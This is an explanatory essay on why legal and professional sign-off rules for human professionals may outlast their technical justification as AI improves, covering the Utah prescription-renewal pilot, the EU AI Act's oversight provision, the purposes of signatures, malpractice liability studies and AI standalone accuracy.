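# Why rules requiring a human professional's sign-off may outlast their technical justification

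## What sign-off rules require

A sign-off rule is a legal or professional requirement that a qualified human review, approve, sign or be present before a piece of work takes effect. Most skilled occupations have such rules. For example, a radiologist reports on a scan, a lawyer signs a court filing, an engineer seals a set of drawings, and a doctor authorises a prescription. Most of these rules date from when only people could do the work. AI systems can now read the scan and draft the filing, and the evidence indicates that they do some tasks as well as the person who signs, but the law still requires that person's approval.

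In a current pilot scheme in Utah, for example, an AI system from the company Doctronic helps with renewals of existing prescriptions. A renewal, unlike a refill, generally needs authorisation from a licensed prescriber, which pharmacists typically cannot give, so patients in places with few clinicians may struggle to renew a drug they already take. State and federal laws do not allow AI programs to handle prescriptions, according to the Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026), but Utah officials waived those requirements and the federal Food and Drug Administration signalled that it did not plan to intervene. Tanner's *States split on regulating AI in medicine* (2026) reported in November that, even with the waiver, the pilot remained in an initial phase in which a licensed practitioner authorises every request. The Utah Medical Licensing Board had recommended in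 April that the state suspend the programme pending further discussion, arguing that a renewal requires clinical reassessment.

Judging whether a required sign-off is still justified starts with reading the rule, which people who work under these rules often find hard. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Work* page explains that the state's medical rules were written on the assumption that a licensed human would do the work. In the office's view, most of those rules are still appropriate, but a few are not, and providers cannot always tell which.

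### Basic terms

A licence is government permission to do work that the law forbids to everyone else. Utah defines a regulated occupation as one that "requires an individual to obtain a state-granted license" (quoted in the Future of Privacy Forum's *Overview of Utah's 2025 Enacted AI Legislation*, 2025). Software is not an individual, so it cannot apply. A licence's scope of practice is the set of acts it covers. A pharmacist's licence, for example, covers dispensing a drug but typically not renewing the prescription for it. Slides on a State of Utah website describe scope of practice, supervision and liability as unsettled for AI systems that behave like supervised or semi-autonomous practitioners.

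Three phrases describe the person's role in the system's decisions. With a human in the loop, a person must approve each case before the output takes effect, as in the first phase of the Doctronic pilot. With a human on the loop, a person monitors the system and can step in, but does not approve each case. With the human out of the loop, the system acts without anyone watching individual cases, although someone may study the results afterwards. The same software can run under any of these arrangements, so the phrases describe how the software is used.

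The technical justification for a sign-off rule is that the system's results are safer or more accurate with a human check than without one. People often compare the system to the professional working alone instead, which can give the wrong answer. Suppose a system misses 5 cancers in every 100 and a radiologist working alone misses 10. If the radiologist reviews the system's output, catches 2 of its 5 misses and overrules none of its correct findings, the pair misses only 3, so the check is justified even though the radiologist is the weaker reader. If the radiologist catches 1 miss but wrongly overrules 3 correct findings, the pair misses 7, and the check does harm.

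A rule can lose its technical justification and still have other reasons to exist. If an AI system drafted court filings without a single error, a lawyer's signature would not make them more accurate, but it would still give the judge a named person to question and punish. Evidence about error rates can show whether the check catches mistakes, but not whether these other reasons are good enough to keep the rule.

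### Five kinds of rule

Sign-off rules differ in what they reserve for a human. *Human-by-Law* (Rinehart, 2026), an essay for the American Enterprise Institute think tank, sorts them into rules about who may act, rules that require human involvement, and rules about who decides, who controls the machine and who bears responsibility. Rinehart offers these categories as examples rather than a complete scheme, and a single statute can fall under several. They are still useful because each kind of rule constrains a system at a different point, even when the system does excellent work.

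Occupational licensing restricts who may do certain kinds of work. Under the California Business and Professions Code's *Section 6125* (2020), nobody may practise law in the state "unless the person is an active licensee of the State Bar". *Business and Professions code section 6126* makes unlicensed practice a misdemeanour, punishable by up to a year in a county jail, a fine of up to $1,000, or both. Neither provision tests the quality of the work, so an unlicensed source breaks the rule even if the contract it drafts is flawless. Rinehart calls licensing the strongest form of exclusion, since a machine cannot qualify by itself, and he estimates that around a fifth of all jobs require formal certification. Licensing can also cover more work than the name of the profession suggests. He cites a federal court in North Carolina that upheld a restriction on drone operators, reasoning that their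 maps and models amounted to "surveying", which requires a state licence.

Licensing rules generally let licensed professionals use AI, and some newer laws set conditions on that use. A 2025 Illinois law on psychotherapy bans therapy by AI alone and lets licensed providers use AI tools only if they review and approve any therapeutic output, according to the Kansas Behavioral Sciences Regulatory Board's *Examples of State Regulation on Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2025). The law thus adds a human review requirement to a rule about who may provide therapy.

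Rinehart's next kind covers staffing: a certain number of people must take part, whatever the equipment can do. Freight-train crews are his example. Medicine has a more intricate one in Germany's ordinance on lung cancer screening, in force since July 2024, which permits low-dose computed tomography (CT) scans of long-term smokers aged 50 to 75. Section 5, in the unofficial translation of the German Federal Ministry for the Environment's *Lungenkrebs-Früherkennungs-Verordnung* (2024), sets out the reading in order:

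1. A specialist radiologist reviews the scan "first without and then making use of software for computer-assisted detection".
2. If that radiologist concludes that the result needs monitoring or diagnosis, a second qualified physician reviews the scan independently, again first without the software and then with it.
3. The two physicians then give a joint final assessment and, where the result needs monitoring, a joint recommendation on when to scan again.

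The ordinance therefore requires the software but does not let it replace a physician. An annex specifies what the software must do, including detecting lung nodules and measuring their volume, while section 1 defines it as a program that "assists medical doctors". Only the first physician's conclusion, not a mark from the software, can send a scan to the second reader. If the first physician finds nothing, nobody else reads it. A first reader must have reviewed at least 200 chest CT examinations in the year before starting, and a second reader must work in an institution that specialises in lung cancer. The ordinance does not explain why the first physician must read the scan before seeing the software's marks, though this order plainly makes it harder to adopt the marks without looking at the scan. But it also means that a physician must still read every scan unaided, however good the software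 becomes.

Rules about who decides let the machine recommend but require a person to make the decision that takes effect. Several such rules apply to insurance. Section 4903 of New York's Insurance Law requires a clinical peer reviewer, such as a licensed physician, to make any "adverse determination" when an insurer reviews whether a treatment qualifies for cover. The provision does not mention AI, but it prevents an insurer from relying on AI alone to refuse cover. As far as this provision goes, software could still approve claims without a clinician, because the legislature required a human decision only for the outcome that hurts the patient. By Rinehart's count, seven states passed laws in the past year that require human involvement in coverage or reimbursement decisions.

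Engineering has the most developed law on control. Its central requirement is responsible charge, defined in the Alabama Administrative Code as "direct control, personal supervision of, and legal responsibility for" the work. The engineer must have made the decisions on technical matters of policy and design, and the same definition links that duty to the seal, the personal stamp an engineer puts on final documents. A late check does not meet this standard. The National Society of Professional Engineers, the profession's American membership body, rules out "reviewing drawings or documents after preparation without involvement in the design and development process" in its position statement *Responsible Charge*. Read literally, that excludes the most natural way of using a capable AI system, which is to let it produce a design and then inspect the result.

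States differ on this point. The California Code of Regulations' *Responsible Charge* defines an engineer in responsible charge as one who "makes or reviews and approves" the engineering decisions, which leaves more room for work that began elsewhere. The North Carolina Board of Examiners for Engineers and Surveyors' *Guidelines on the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Engineering and Surveying Services* (2025) are stricter. They require a licensee to exercise direct control, oversee all data inputs and "be capable of reproducing the output independently from any AI program". The last condition limits the permitted use of AI to what the engineer could have done without it. An engineer could not use a sound design from an AI system if nobody on the project could have produced it unaided, however well the system performed in tests.

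The last kind of rule determines who is responsible for the work. Under Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, which governs civil cases in US federal courts, every filing "must be signed by at least one attorney of record in the attorney's name", according to the text reproduced by EDRM, an organisation for legal discovery practice. A party without a lawyer signs personally. The rule does not mention who or what drafted the document, but it does attach a certification. The Tennessee Courts' *Rule 11.02* has the same structure: whoever presents a paper to the court certifies, after "an inquiry reasonable under the circumstances", that it has no improper purpose and that its legal arguments have a basis in existing law or in a serious argument for changing it. The certification applies to filing, submitting or later advocating the paper as well as to signing it, so a lawyer cannot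 avoid the duty by not signing.

Corporate officers must similarly certify regulatory filings, as Rinehart notes, and a broker-dealer must supervise its trading algorithms. The officers' certificate comes from the company's management and is distinct from an outside auditor's opinion, but it works the same way as the lawyer's. It identifies who will answer if the figures are false, even though nobody expects that person to have prepared every figure.

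Evidence that an AI system performs well bears directly on a rule like Germany's second reading, which presumably exists because two physicians catch more than one does. It is a much weaker argument against Rule 11, which would serve part of its purpose even if no filing ever contained a mistake.

### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the AI Act, the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence, is the best-known legal provision on human oversight of AI, but it does not require sign-off for most of the systems it covers. It applies to "high-risk" systems, including those used for employment decisions, credit scoring, education and the administration of justice. Providers, the companies that put these systems on the market, must design them so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The European Commission's *Article 14* page has the current text.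 The people overseeing a system must be able to understand what it can and cannot do, interpret its output correctly and stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output when the evidence or one's own judgement should have led to rejecting it. They must also be able to decide "in any particular situation, not to use" the system, to override or reverse its output, and to halt it with a stop button or similar means.

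None of this requires a human to approve every case. Bauer (2026), who runs a compliance advisory firm, writes in *Doctrine as a Fixed Point*, a formal model of liability for failed oversight, that the article requires only that a human be able to override the system, not that one be present. A person on the loop can satisfy it. The measures must match the risk, the system's autonomy and the context of use, so a provider might conclude that some uses need case-by-case approval, but the article leaves that open. Article 26 obliges the deployer, the organisation that uses the system, to assign oversight to competent, trained staff with enough authority to exercise it.

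Paragraph 5 is the exception because it does require sign-off. Where a system identifies people remotely from biometric data such as faces, the deployer may not act on a match unless at least two competent people have separately verified and confirmed it. The requirement does not apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law considers it disproportionate.

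None of these duties applies yet. The high-risk rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but days before that date the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as hiring and credit, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already fall under EU safety legislation. The official reason was that the technical standards and the national authorities that would enforce the rules were behind schedule. The legislators did not argue that human oversight had become less necessary.

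Another change in the same regulation may outlast the delay. The new Article 2(13) allows limits on several of the Act's requirements, including Article 14, for certain regulated products whose own safety legislation already gives equal or better protection. The Commission has until 2 August 2027 to specify which products and duties this covers. Readers will have to check the sectoral law to find out what oversight those products require.

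Compliance is also hard to check, whatever the timetable, because the output does not show whether the overseer could have overridden it. A regulator can see that a company appointed and trained an overseer, but Bauer considers such procedure a poor proxy for the ability to override. He also points to the Commission's draft guidelines on classification, under which adding a person does not take a system out of the high-risk class if that person cannot overturn the result.

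### Telling review from a formality

The most specific attempt to say when a human check is real comes from Utah. On 24 November 2026 the state's AI office, working with a legislator, published draft language on clinical AI for the 2027 legislative session. It has no bill number, and the office describes it as open to change. Nonalgorithmic's *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement* (2026), an article on a website about AI in medicine, sets out its definition. Review is meaningful, under the draft, when a licensed provider has judged "the specific output for the specific individual" and could have altered or refused it, all before the patient receives anything. The draft then rules out five practices:

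- spot checks, in which a clinician reads only some of what the system produces;
- review that comes once the patient already has the result;
- confirming only that the system ran or that a form is complete;
- approval by default, where a decision takes effect if no clinician intervenes;
- review under conditions that prevent real judgement, because the clinician's caseload is too heavy, the time too short or the information too thin.

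Sampling is a sound way to estimate a system's error rate, and a hospital that examines outcomes afterwards may discover a fault that no single reviewer would notice. But sampling cannot protect a patient whose case fell outside the sample, and reviewing outcomes comes too late for one who has already taken the wrong dose. The draft treats both as quality control and does not accept them as a substitute for a clinician's judgement of the case. Confirming that a form is complete is an even weaker substitute, because a person without a medical licence could do it equally well.

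The fourth exclusion matters most because it covers all human-on-the-loop oversight. A clinician who watches a stream of automated decisions, with a working stop button and full authority to use it, could satisfy Article 14 of the AI Act but would not be carrying out meaningful review under the Utah draft. European legislators wanted to make sure that people could intervene, while Utah's drafters wanted to know whether anyone had actually examined the decisions. Anyone who cites "human oversight" as a safeguard should specify which of these they mean.

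The first four practices can be detected from a description of the workflow, but the fifth has to be measured. A clinician who must approve 400 outputs in an eight-hour shift has 72 seconds for each, with no breaks. Whether that is enough depends on the task and on what the screen displays. It may be enough for a routine renewal with recent blood results shown alongside, but would not be if the results were in another system. The rate at which reviewers reject outputs is of limited help, because an excellent system and a reviewer who has stopped reading would both produce a rate near zero.

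Rules that look strict can fail to address this last point. Germany's screening ordinance passes the first four tests easily because a physician reads every scan before any result goes out, and nothing proceeds by default. It requires each reader to review a minimum number of scans a year but sets no daily maximum and no minimum time per scan, so a clinic could comply with section 5 and still hurry its radiologists through the unaided reading.

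Under Utah's draft definition, a clinician can meaningfully review an output they first see when it is finished, provided the patient has not yet received it. The National Society of Professional Engineers would not accept that for a design. North Carolina's engineers must have authority to review, change, reject or approve both work in progress and final work, according to a North Carolina Department of Transportation (2026) ethics course's summary of the state's rule. This may be because a finished drawing can conceal the assumptions behind it, and an engineer who was absent when the project team made them may have no practical way to find out what they were. The same could be true of some medical outputs, and the Utah draft addresses this only by requiring enough information.

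### How to read a rule

The first question about a sign-off requirement is whether it is legally binding. In January 2026, the Idaho Board of Licensure of Professional Engineers and Professional Land Surveyors sent its licensees a national position statement on AI. The board's covering letter, *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence in Engineering and Surveying* (2026), stated that Idaho had not adopted the statement into law or rule. Such a document does not legally bind a firm, although a board may well consult it when judging professional conduct. If a text is binding, the answers to four further questions give a reader most of what they need to know about it.

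1. Which act does the rule reserve? The verb and its object usually settle this. Practising law, presenting a paper to a court, refusing an insurance claim and sealing a drawing are all narrower than "doing the work", and whatever lies outside the reserved act may already be open to an AI system without any change in the law.

2. Which person must perform it? Some rules require any licence holder, others a specialist with a record of recent cases, and Rule 11 accepts a litigant with no qualification at all. The person who performs the act may also differ from the person who bears the duty. In Germany a radiologist reads the scan, but the ordinance places the obligation on the facility's "radiation protection executive", who must ensure that the reading happens as section 5 prescribes.

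3. Does the act come before or after the work takes effect? Utah's statute on engineers' seals, in the copy held by the legal research site Counsel Stack, includes a provision under which the engineer reviews the work for compliance and makes any necessary corrections before submitting the final plan to a building official for a permit. That is sign-off before effect. A duty to monitor a system, or to inspect its results later, puts the human on the loop or out of it, whatever the rule's title may be.

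4. What happens if nobody does it? The consequence may fall on the work, on the person or on both. A federal court must strike an unsigned filing unless someone promptly corrects the omission, so there the work itself fails. A lawyer who signs carelessly faces sanctions, and Richmond (2025), in *Rule 11 Signature Requirement*, lists several other federal provisions under which courts can punish misconduct in litigation, many of them concerned with the exchange of evidence before trial. In North Carolina the engineering board can restrict a licensee's area of practice, impose further education or require a new examination. The German ordinance contains no penalty clause of its own, which sends the reader to the Radiation Protection Act under which the ministry issued it.

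## What a professional's signature is for

Statutes usually make clear which act they reserve for a professional, but they seldom explain why. Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023), in *Humans in the Loop*, observe that policymakers who insist on a human rarely specify what they want that person to do, which makes it impossible to tell whether the requirement has worked. The three law professors list nine roles that a human might play:

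- corrective: catching errors, adapting a general recommendation to an unusual case, or counteracting bias;
- resilience: taking over, or stopping the system, when it breaks down;
- justificatory: giving reasons for the decision;
- dignitary: showing respect for the person whom the decision affects;
- accountability: bearing the liability or the blame;
- stand-in: showing that somebody has done something about the risks of automation;
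- friction: slowing the process down;
- "warm body": keeping a human in a job;
- interface: passing information between the system and the people who use it.

The list is not exhaustive, and one person often fills several roles. Only correction and, to some extent, resilience belong to the technical justification for a sign-off rule. A legislature may even accept less accurate decisions for the sake of one of the other roles. If a hospital found that its reviewers added more errors than they removed, it would still need to know what else their signatures achieved, and whether an insurer, a company licence, an appeal or a good record could achieve it instead.

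### Someone to answer for harm

Suppose a physician renews a drug that the patient should no longer be taking, and the patient comes to harm. To win a malpractice claim, the patient must prove that the physician owed a duty of care, breached it and thereby caused the injury. If the claim succeeds, an insurer typically pays, and the licensing board can separately discipline the physician. Jaiswal and colleagues, writing in JAMA Internal Medicine in August 2026, describe this as a short line of responsibility, made up of a named clinician, a licence, a board and a malpractice insurer. They find five parties behind an automated renewal like Doctronic's. Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026) lists them as the company that built the system, a doctor under contract who had checked some earlier renewals, the state agency, the pharmacy and the patient, who accepted the company's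 terms.

Apart from the patient, that leaves four possible defendants. This could in principle be better than having one, but each can blame another, and legal documents weaken the claim against the most obvious one, Doctronic. Jaiswal and colleagues report that the company's terms cap damages, require individual arbitration and deny that the service creates a physician–patient relationship. Utah's agreement with Doctronic also relieves it of the usual duty to keep each patient's medical record and provide it on request, and without a record a patient may find it very hard to prove a breach.

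The Utah Department of Commerce's *Doctronic Final Agreement* (2026) preserves the legal remedies of anyone harmed by the system, and Doctronic carries malpractice insurance. But liability insurance pays only if somebody is liable. In Marketplace's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI* (2026), Michelle Mello, a professor of health law at Stanford, explained that the courts had not yet decided whether the company bears the responsibility that a signing doctor normally would, mostly because nobody had brought the question before them.

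A clinician's signature can also shield an AI developer from a patient's lawsuit. Under the learned intermediary doctrine in US law, a drug manufacturer that has adequately warned the prescribing clinician of a risk is not liable for failing to warn the patient. In *Who bears liability when AI gives bad prescribing advice*, Etkin and Joralemon (2026) argue that the doctrine may also protect an AI developer as long as a clinician mediates between the system and the patient. Without a clinician, the developer has a duty to warn the patient directly. They exclude automated renewals because these raise separate licensing questions, but their reasoning suggests that patients might gain a claim against the developer when a legislature drops the signature requirement. A federal court moved in that direction in May 2025, in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, when it held that a chatbot could count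 as a product for claims of defective design despite the disclaimers in its terms of service. The parties settled before any appeal.

As long as a clinician remains involved, most of the legal liability stays with the clinician. Most legal experts consider the human professional responsible for a decision that AI only assisted, according to *Ethical and Legal Challenges of Partially and Fully Autonomous AI in Healthcare*. *From Algorithm to Bedside* notes that device manufacturers often disclaim responsibility.

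Compensation does not depend on a signature. A statute could name one party who must pay, forbid that party from capping damages, and require it to carry insurance and keep records. Utah's draft law on clinical AI would do part of this by letting patients sue whoever controls an autonomous system as they would a health care provider.

The threat of punishment is harder to replace. Haupt points out in *Governing A.I.'s Professional Advice* that it may prompt a person to keep to professional standards but is unlikely to have that effect on software. Regulators could discipline the programmers, but that makes less sense the more the system's behaviour comes from its own learning. Licensing the service itself might restore some of the threat, and ALEC's *Clinical AI Services Act*, a draft model bill for US states, would move towards that. A regulator that suspended the licence would stop every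 copy of the system at once, which no board can do to a profession. But the licence would not give any particular employee the personal reason to be careful that a physician has.

### How jurors judge a reviewer who overrules AI

Liability also affects how professionals review. Michael Bernstein, a psychologist at Brown University, and colleagues studied this by asking more than 1,300 adults to act as jurors in hypothetical malpractice cases, as described in Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025). In one case a radiologist missed bleeding in a stroke patient's brain. In the other, a radiologist missed an abnormality in a patient's chest, and the patient died after a delay in treatment. The researchers randomly assigned participants to one of five versions. The radiologist made the same mistake in each, and only the information about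 AI changed. The results for the brain bleed were as follows:

| Version of the case | Jurors siding with the patient |
|---|---|
| No AI involved | 56.3% |
| AI also missed the bleed | 50% |
| AI also missed the bleed, and jurors knew how often its negative results are wrong | about 33% |
| AI flagged the bleed | 72.9% |
| AI flagged the bleed, and jurors knew that half of its flags are false alarms | 48.8% |

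According to Nonalgorithmic, 652 people judged this case, or around 130 for each version if the groups were equal, so small differences mean little. *Juror perception of radiologist liability can be affected by artificial intelligence* (Xi and Shroff, 2025) reports that the drop from 56.3% to 50% when the AI had made the same mistake was not statistically significant. The rise of nearly 17 points when the AI had flagged the bleed is much harder to attribute to chance. Radiologists thus gained no clear protection when the AI agreed with them, and many more people judged against them when it correctly disagreed.

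The false-alarm figure removed that penalty. If half of a system's flags are wrong, a careful radiologist has to reject about half of them, so rejecting one doesn't suggest carelessness. Bernstein suspects that without the figure, people assume AI gets everything right.

The same group then studied whether the order of reading matters. In an experiment published in Nature Health in March 2026, 282 participants considered a radiologist who had dismissed a correct AI flag and missed a brain bleed. The radiologist had read the scan either once, after seeing the flag, or twice, before and after seeing it. Nearly 75% found a breach of the duty of care after a single reading, against 53% after two, according to Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception*. The patient's injury and the radiologist's conclusion were identical, so the second reading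 added only the appearance of care, or perhaps evidence of it. Germany's lung screening ordinance already requires radiologists to read the scan both before and after seeing the AI result. AJMC (2026), a managed care journal, cautioned that nobody yet knows whether a double reading would also protect a radiologist when the AI misses the abnormality.

Lay jurors may not be the only people who think this way. Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026), in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, included German physicians because German courts rely heavily on independent medical experts instead of juries. They also repeated an experiment on US adults from Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021), in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*. Participants read about a woman with ovarian cancer who came to harm after chemotherapy. An AI had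 recommended either the standard dose or a nonstandard one, and the physician had accepted or rejected its advice. Participants rated from 1 to 7 whether a reasonably careful practitioner could have made the same decision.

When the AI recommended standard care, US adults gave physicians who accepted its advice an average rating of 5.45 and those who rejected it 4.74. German physicians gave 6.03 and 5.31, almost the same gap. When the AI recommended a nonstandard dose, both groups gave statistically equivalent ratings to physicians who accepted the advice and those who rejected it. Physicians therefore seem to be penalised for overruling AI mainly when they also depart from ordinary practice. The penalty was modest, since even the lowest average was on the favourable side of the scale.

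These are judgements on short written cases, and most real malpractice claims settle out of court. But professionals can become cautious without a verdict. In *Radiologist Perceptions of an AI Tool for Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection in Teleradiology*, a survey of radiologists who used an AI tool to detect brain bleeds remotely, 21 of 65 respondents worried about their legal position when they overrode the tool. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, cites a September 2026 article reporting that the body that handles negligence claims for England's National Health Service had received its first claims naming AI as a possible factor.

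A cautious radiologist would read each scan before looking at the AI's result and keep the system's error rates to hand. Etkin and Joralemon advise clinicians to document why they accepted or rejected a system's suggestion, and that too would help in court. These precautions take time but are compatible with good review. The other obvious precaution is to go along with the AI's flag even when unpersuaded by it. Grayson Baird, a co-author of both radiology studies, argues that radiologists have an incentive not to disagree with AI because it will count against them if they are wrong, and that patients then undergo unnecessary scans and tests and suffer unnecessary anxiety.

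Tacconelli and colleagues see their results as good news because malpractice law need not deter physicians from using AI. The results are less encouraging for sign-off rules, because a reviewer can correct a system only by disagreeing with it, and some disagreements increase the reviewer's risk of liability. A rule that relies on one signature both to catch errors and to assign blame may therefore catch fewer errors than its drafters expected.

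### The moral crumple zone

Another objection is that the person who signs may be the wrong person to blame. Crootof and colleagues accept that a human in the loop can legitimately bear responsibility, but only if that person has the power, information, judgement and time to make the final decision. Someone without these is what Elish and Hwang call a "liability sponge", a person who takes the blame for an outcome they could not affect. Elish later called such a person a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. By taking the blame, the human operator protects the technology and the people who designed, bought and deployed it.

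The usual example is the Uber test vehicle that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. Htin recounts in *Redefining the Standard of Human Oversight for AI Negligence* that the automated system failed to classify the pedestrian correctly while the safety driver was streaming a television programme. Uber reached a civil settlement with the victim's family, and prosecutors charged the driver with negligent homicide. The driver was at fault, but Uber had given a person the job of passively watching a system that seldom needed help, which people do badly. The same objection applies to a clinician who signs every output and has 72 seconds to approve each one.

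Htin would keep the human reviewer but shift much of the legal burden to the organisation using the system and to its developer. An organisation that put a person in the loop would be negligent unless it had designed the work around what people can do, for example by displaying the system's uncertainty and training staff on how the system fails. If a system caused a harm that nobody could explain, courts would presume the developer negligent unless it could show that it had followed a recognised standard for managing risk. Both the organisation and the developer would have to monitor the system after release and report failures. The reviewer would then answer only for a task that a competent person could perform.

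This is a good answer for checks that depend on ordinary professional knowledge, such as whether a patient has had a recent blood test. It is less convincing for systems that perceive more than people can, as Htin's own discussion of negligence helps to show. US courts often judge negligence by the Learned Hand formula, under which a party is negligent if

B < P × L,

where B is the burden of a precaution, P the probability of the harm it would prevent and L the size of the loss. Suppose that a second look at a scan costs $20 of a radiologist's time and prevents a $500,000 loss once in every 5,000 scans. The expected saving is $100, so it is negligent to skip the second look. But if the AI has found a pattern in the pixels that is invisible to the human eye, looking again prevents nothing. Htin describes the burden in such cases as approaching infinity, because no amount of effort would let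 the radiologist verify the result. Better screens and training will not change that. A signature on such a result assigns blame without recording a judgement, and an insurance policy that the developer paid for would compensate the patient without needing a scapegoat.

### Reasons and loyalty

People who lose a benefit, a job or their liberty usually want to know why, so that they can accept the decision or contest it. Explaining a decision demands more of the professional than being accountable for it, because the professional must understand how the system reached its result. Crootof and colleagues warn that without this understanding, the explanation is only a rationalisation after the fact. They cite a study by Martin and Waldman in which people saw legal decisions as less legitimate the more AI was involved, although the source of the data mattered far more to them than who or what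 had decided.

An appeal can supply most of this without a signature on every case. People who receive what they asked for rarely demand reasons, and New York's rule on insurance denials already reserves human judgement for refusals. But an appeal helps only people who know they need one. Michigan's unemployment agency used an automated system called MIDAS to accuse people of fraud. It sent questionnaires to online mailboxes that many claimants never checked, and when they did not reply, it began to take money from their wages and tax refunds. A later audit found that 93% of its accusations were wrong, compared with 44% when a human had reviewed the case. After a class action, the state agreed to involve a person in every finding of fraud. A cheaper remedy might have been to take no money until a claimant had replied or had a hearing. Under either arrangement, a failure to reply would no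 longer have been enough for the agency to take someone's money.

Professionals also owe their clients legal duties of loyalty and competent care, because clients cannot easily judge the advice they receive. Haupt argues that these duties should still apply when AI gives the advice, and she cites Pasquale's view that the maker of a diagnostic device should meet the same standards as the physician the device replaces. A legislature could therefore place the duties on a company. It might have to do so expressly, because the duties normally arise from a professional relationship, which Doctronic disclaims in its terms.

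A professional's signature protects the client only if the professional is free to refuse when whoever pays them wants approval. A family doctor who refuses to renew a prescription may lose a little income, but a physician on contract to review a company's renewals could lose the contract. Both signatures would satisfy a rule that required only a licence, but the contracted physician's gives the patient much less protection against the company's commercial interests.

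### The right to a human decision

Some European writers regard human involvement in important decisions about people as a fundamental right. They argue that letting a machine make such a decision treats the person as an object, or as what the legal scholar Lee Bygrave calls a "data shadow", however accurate the result. Bygrave sees this concern behind the EU's restrictions on automated decisions. Others reject the argument. Tal Zarsky, who has set it out in detail, calls it "neo-Luddite".

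Crootof and colleagues distinguish two versions of the argument. In the strong version, human involvement is itself a form of respect, so no insurer, licence or record could replace it. In the weaker version, a human matters because they can listen, consider unusual circumstances and change the result. A hearing or an appeal could do this too, and would often do it better than a reviewer the affected person never meets.

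Even the strong version does not obviously support a mandatory signature. It requires a person's attention, and a hurried approval involves very little. If the right belongs to the person the decision affects, that person should presumably be able to waive it. A patient who would rather renew a blood pressure drug for $4 in a minute than wait for an appointment does not seem to suffer an indignity. The argument therefore supports a right to request a human better than a rule that imposes one on everybody. Allowing waivers is also a problem, because people may give up the right in terms of service they have not read, or because the human alternative is slow or expensive.

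### Deliberate delay

Human slowness can itself be useful. For example, regulators could curb high-frequency trading by requiring a person to approve each trade. The person would be there only to slow trading down, so a fixed waiting period or a limit on the number of transactions would work equally well, and neither would require a licensed professional.

Some delays help only if the professional uses them to think. Htin describes a sentencing procedure in which judges must enter their own reasoning before they see an algorithm's risk score, so that the score does not anchor their judgement. Prescription renewals may combine this kind of delay with the kind that simply slows things down. Alan Smith, the family physician who chairs Utah's medical licensing board, told the Associated Press that when he sees patients after six months, he often finds that their medical history or situation has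 changed. The benefit comes from the appointment, which patients attend because they need a signature. A rule requiring a yearly appointment could preserve that benefit while letting software handle the renewals in between.

### If the system were perfect

Imagining that the system never makes a mistake helps show which purposes a sign-off rule serves. The signature would no longer be needed to correct errors, and most of the need for someone to answer for harm would disappear too. Correctly chosen drugs would still cause side effects, but malpractice law does not generally compensate patients for those now. A power cut or cyberattack could still disable the system, so a hospital would need people who could work without it, but approving flawless outputs all day would not keep them in practice.

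Reasons would still matter, because a person whose claim the system correctly refuses deserves an explanation. The strong version of the dignity argument would be unaffected, since it never depended on error rates. In both cases the affected person needs someone to talk to, which a signature on a file does not provide. Some delays would still be useful, particularly where people need time to change their minds, but a waiting period would be enough.

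Loyalty is more complicated because a system that perfectly pursued its owner's interests could still serve a patient badly. Accuracy tests might not reveal this. Requiring an independent professional's signature might help expose it, if that professional could see what the system had been set to achieve. The Rule 11 certification that a court filing has no improper purpose would also still matter, because a flawlessly drafted complaint can be used to harass an opponent. Somebody should vouch for the motive, but that person need not be a lawyer, since the rule already lets unrepresented parties sign for themselves.

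Protecting jobs would still be a reason to require a signature even if the system were perfect, and the requirement serves that purpose very well. Legislators rarely give this reason, but Crootof and colleagues note that doctors, lawyers and fighter pilots have all resisted the idea that machines could replace them. Pasquale openly defends protecting jobs, arguing that meaningful work matters to people's self-worth and to how communities govern themselves. But this puts the reviewer's interests ahead of those of the people the decision affects. With a perfect system, patients would still pay fees and wait for a review that could not prevent any injuries.

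## How well AI systems do the work alone

A system's standalone performance is how well it does when no human alters its output. This is not enough to determine whether a sign-off rule is technically justified, but it limits how much a reviewer can improve the results. If a system misses 2 cancers in every 10,000 scans, the reviewer can catch at most those 2, and may wrongly overrule the system on any of the other 9,998.

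Many published scores measure how well a doctor and an AI system work together, or how well the AI answers exam questions, rather than how well it does the work alone. *Medical AI needs rigorous superintelligence tests, Nature Medicine warns* (GMJ News, 2026) reports that researchers consider current medical benchmarks inadequate and are calling for standardised tests built around clinical tasks.

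### What makes a good test

The right comparison for an AI system is an ordinary professional working under ordinary conditions, because that is who signs off if the rule stays. A panel of leading specialists would be too high a standard, and a generalist without reference books would be too low.

Real cases are better than invented ones for testing an AI system, partly because they come in their natural proportions. Most breast screening scans are normal, so a test in which half the scans show cancer gives little idea of how many healthy women the system would call back for unnecessary examinations.

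A test also needs a source of correct answers. If the answers are expert opinions, a system is marked wrong whenever it disagrees with the experts, even if they were mistaken. Outcomes are a better standard. The choice of standard affects the results in *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*, a study of mammograms from Norway's screening programme. The newer version of a commercial AI system gave its highest risk score to 93.5% of the cancers found at screening, up from 87.1% for the older version. But for interval cancers, which come to light between screening rounds after a clear result, the figures were 44.5% for the newer version and 45.0% for the older one. The software had improved only at flagging cancers that radiologists find, not those they miss. The researchers suggest that standalone accuracy may have reached a plateau, since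 several competing systems get almost the same results on Norwegian data.

Funding also matters, because developers pay for much of this research and can choose what the AI is compared with, which cases it is tested on and whether to publish the results.

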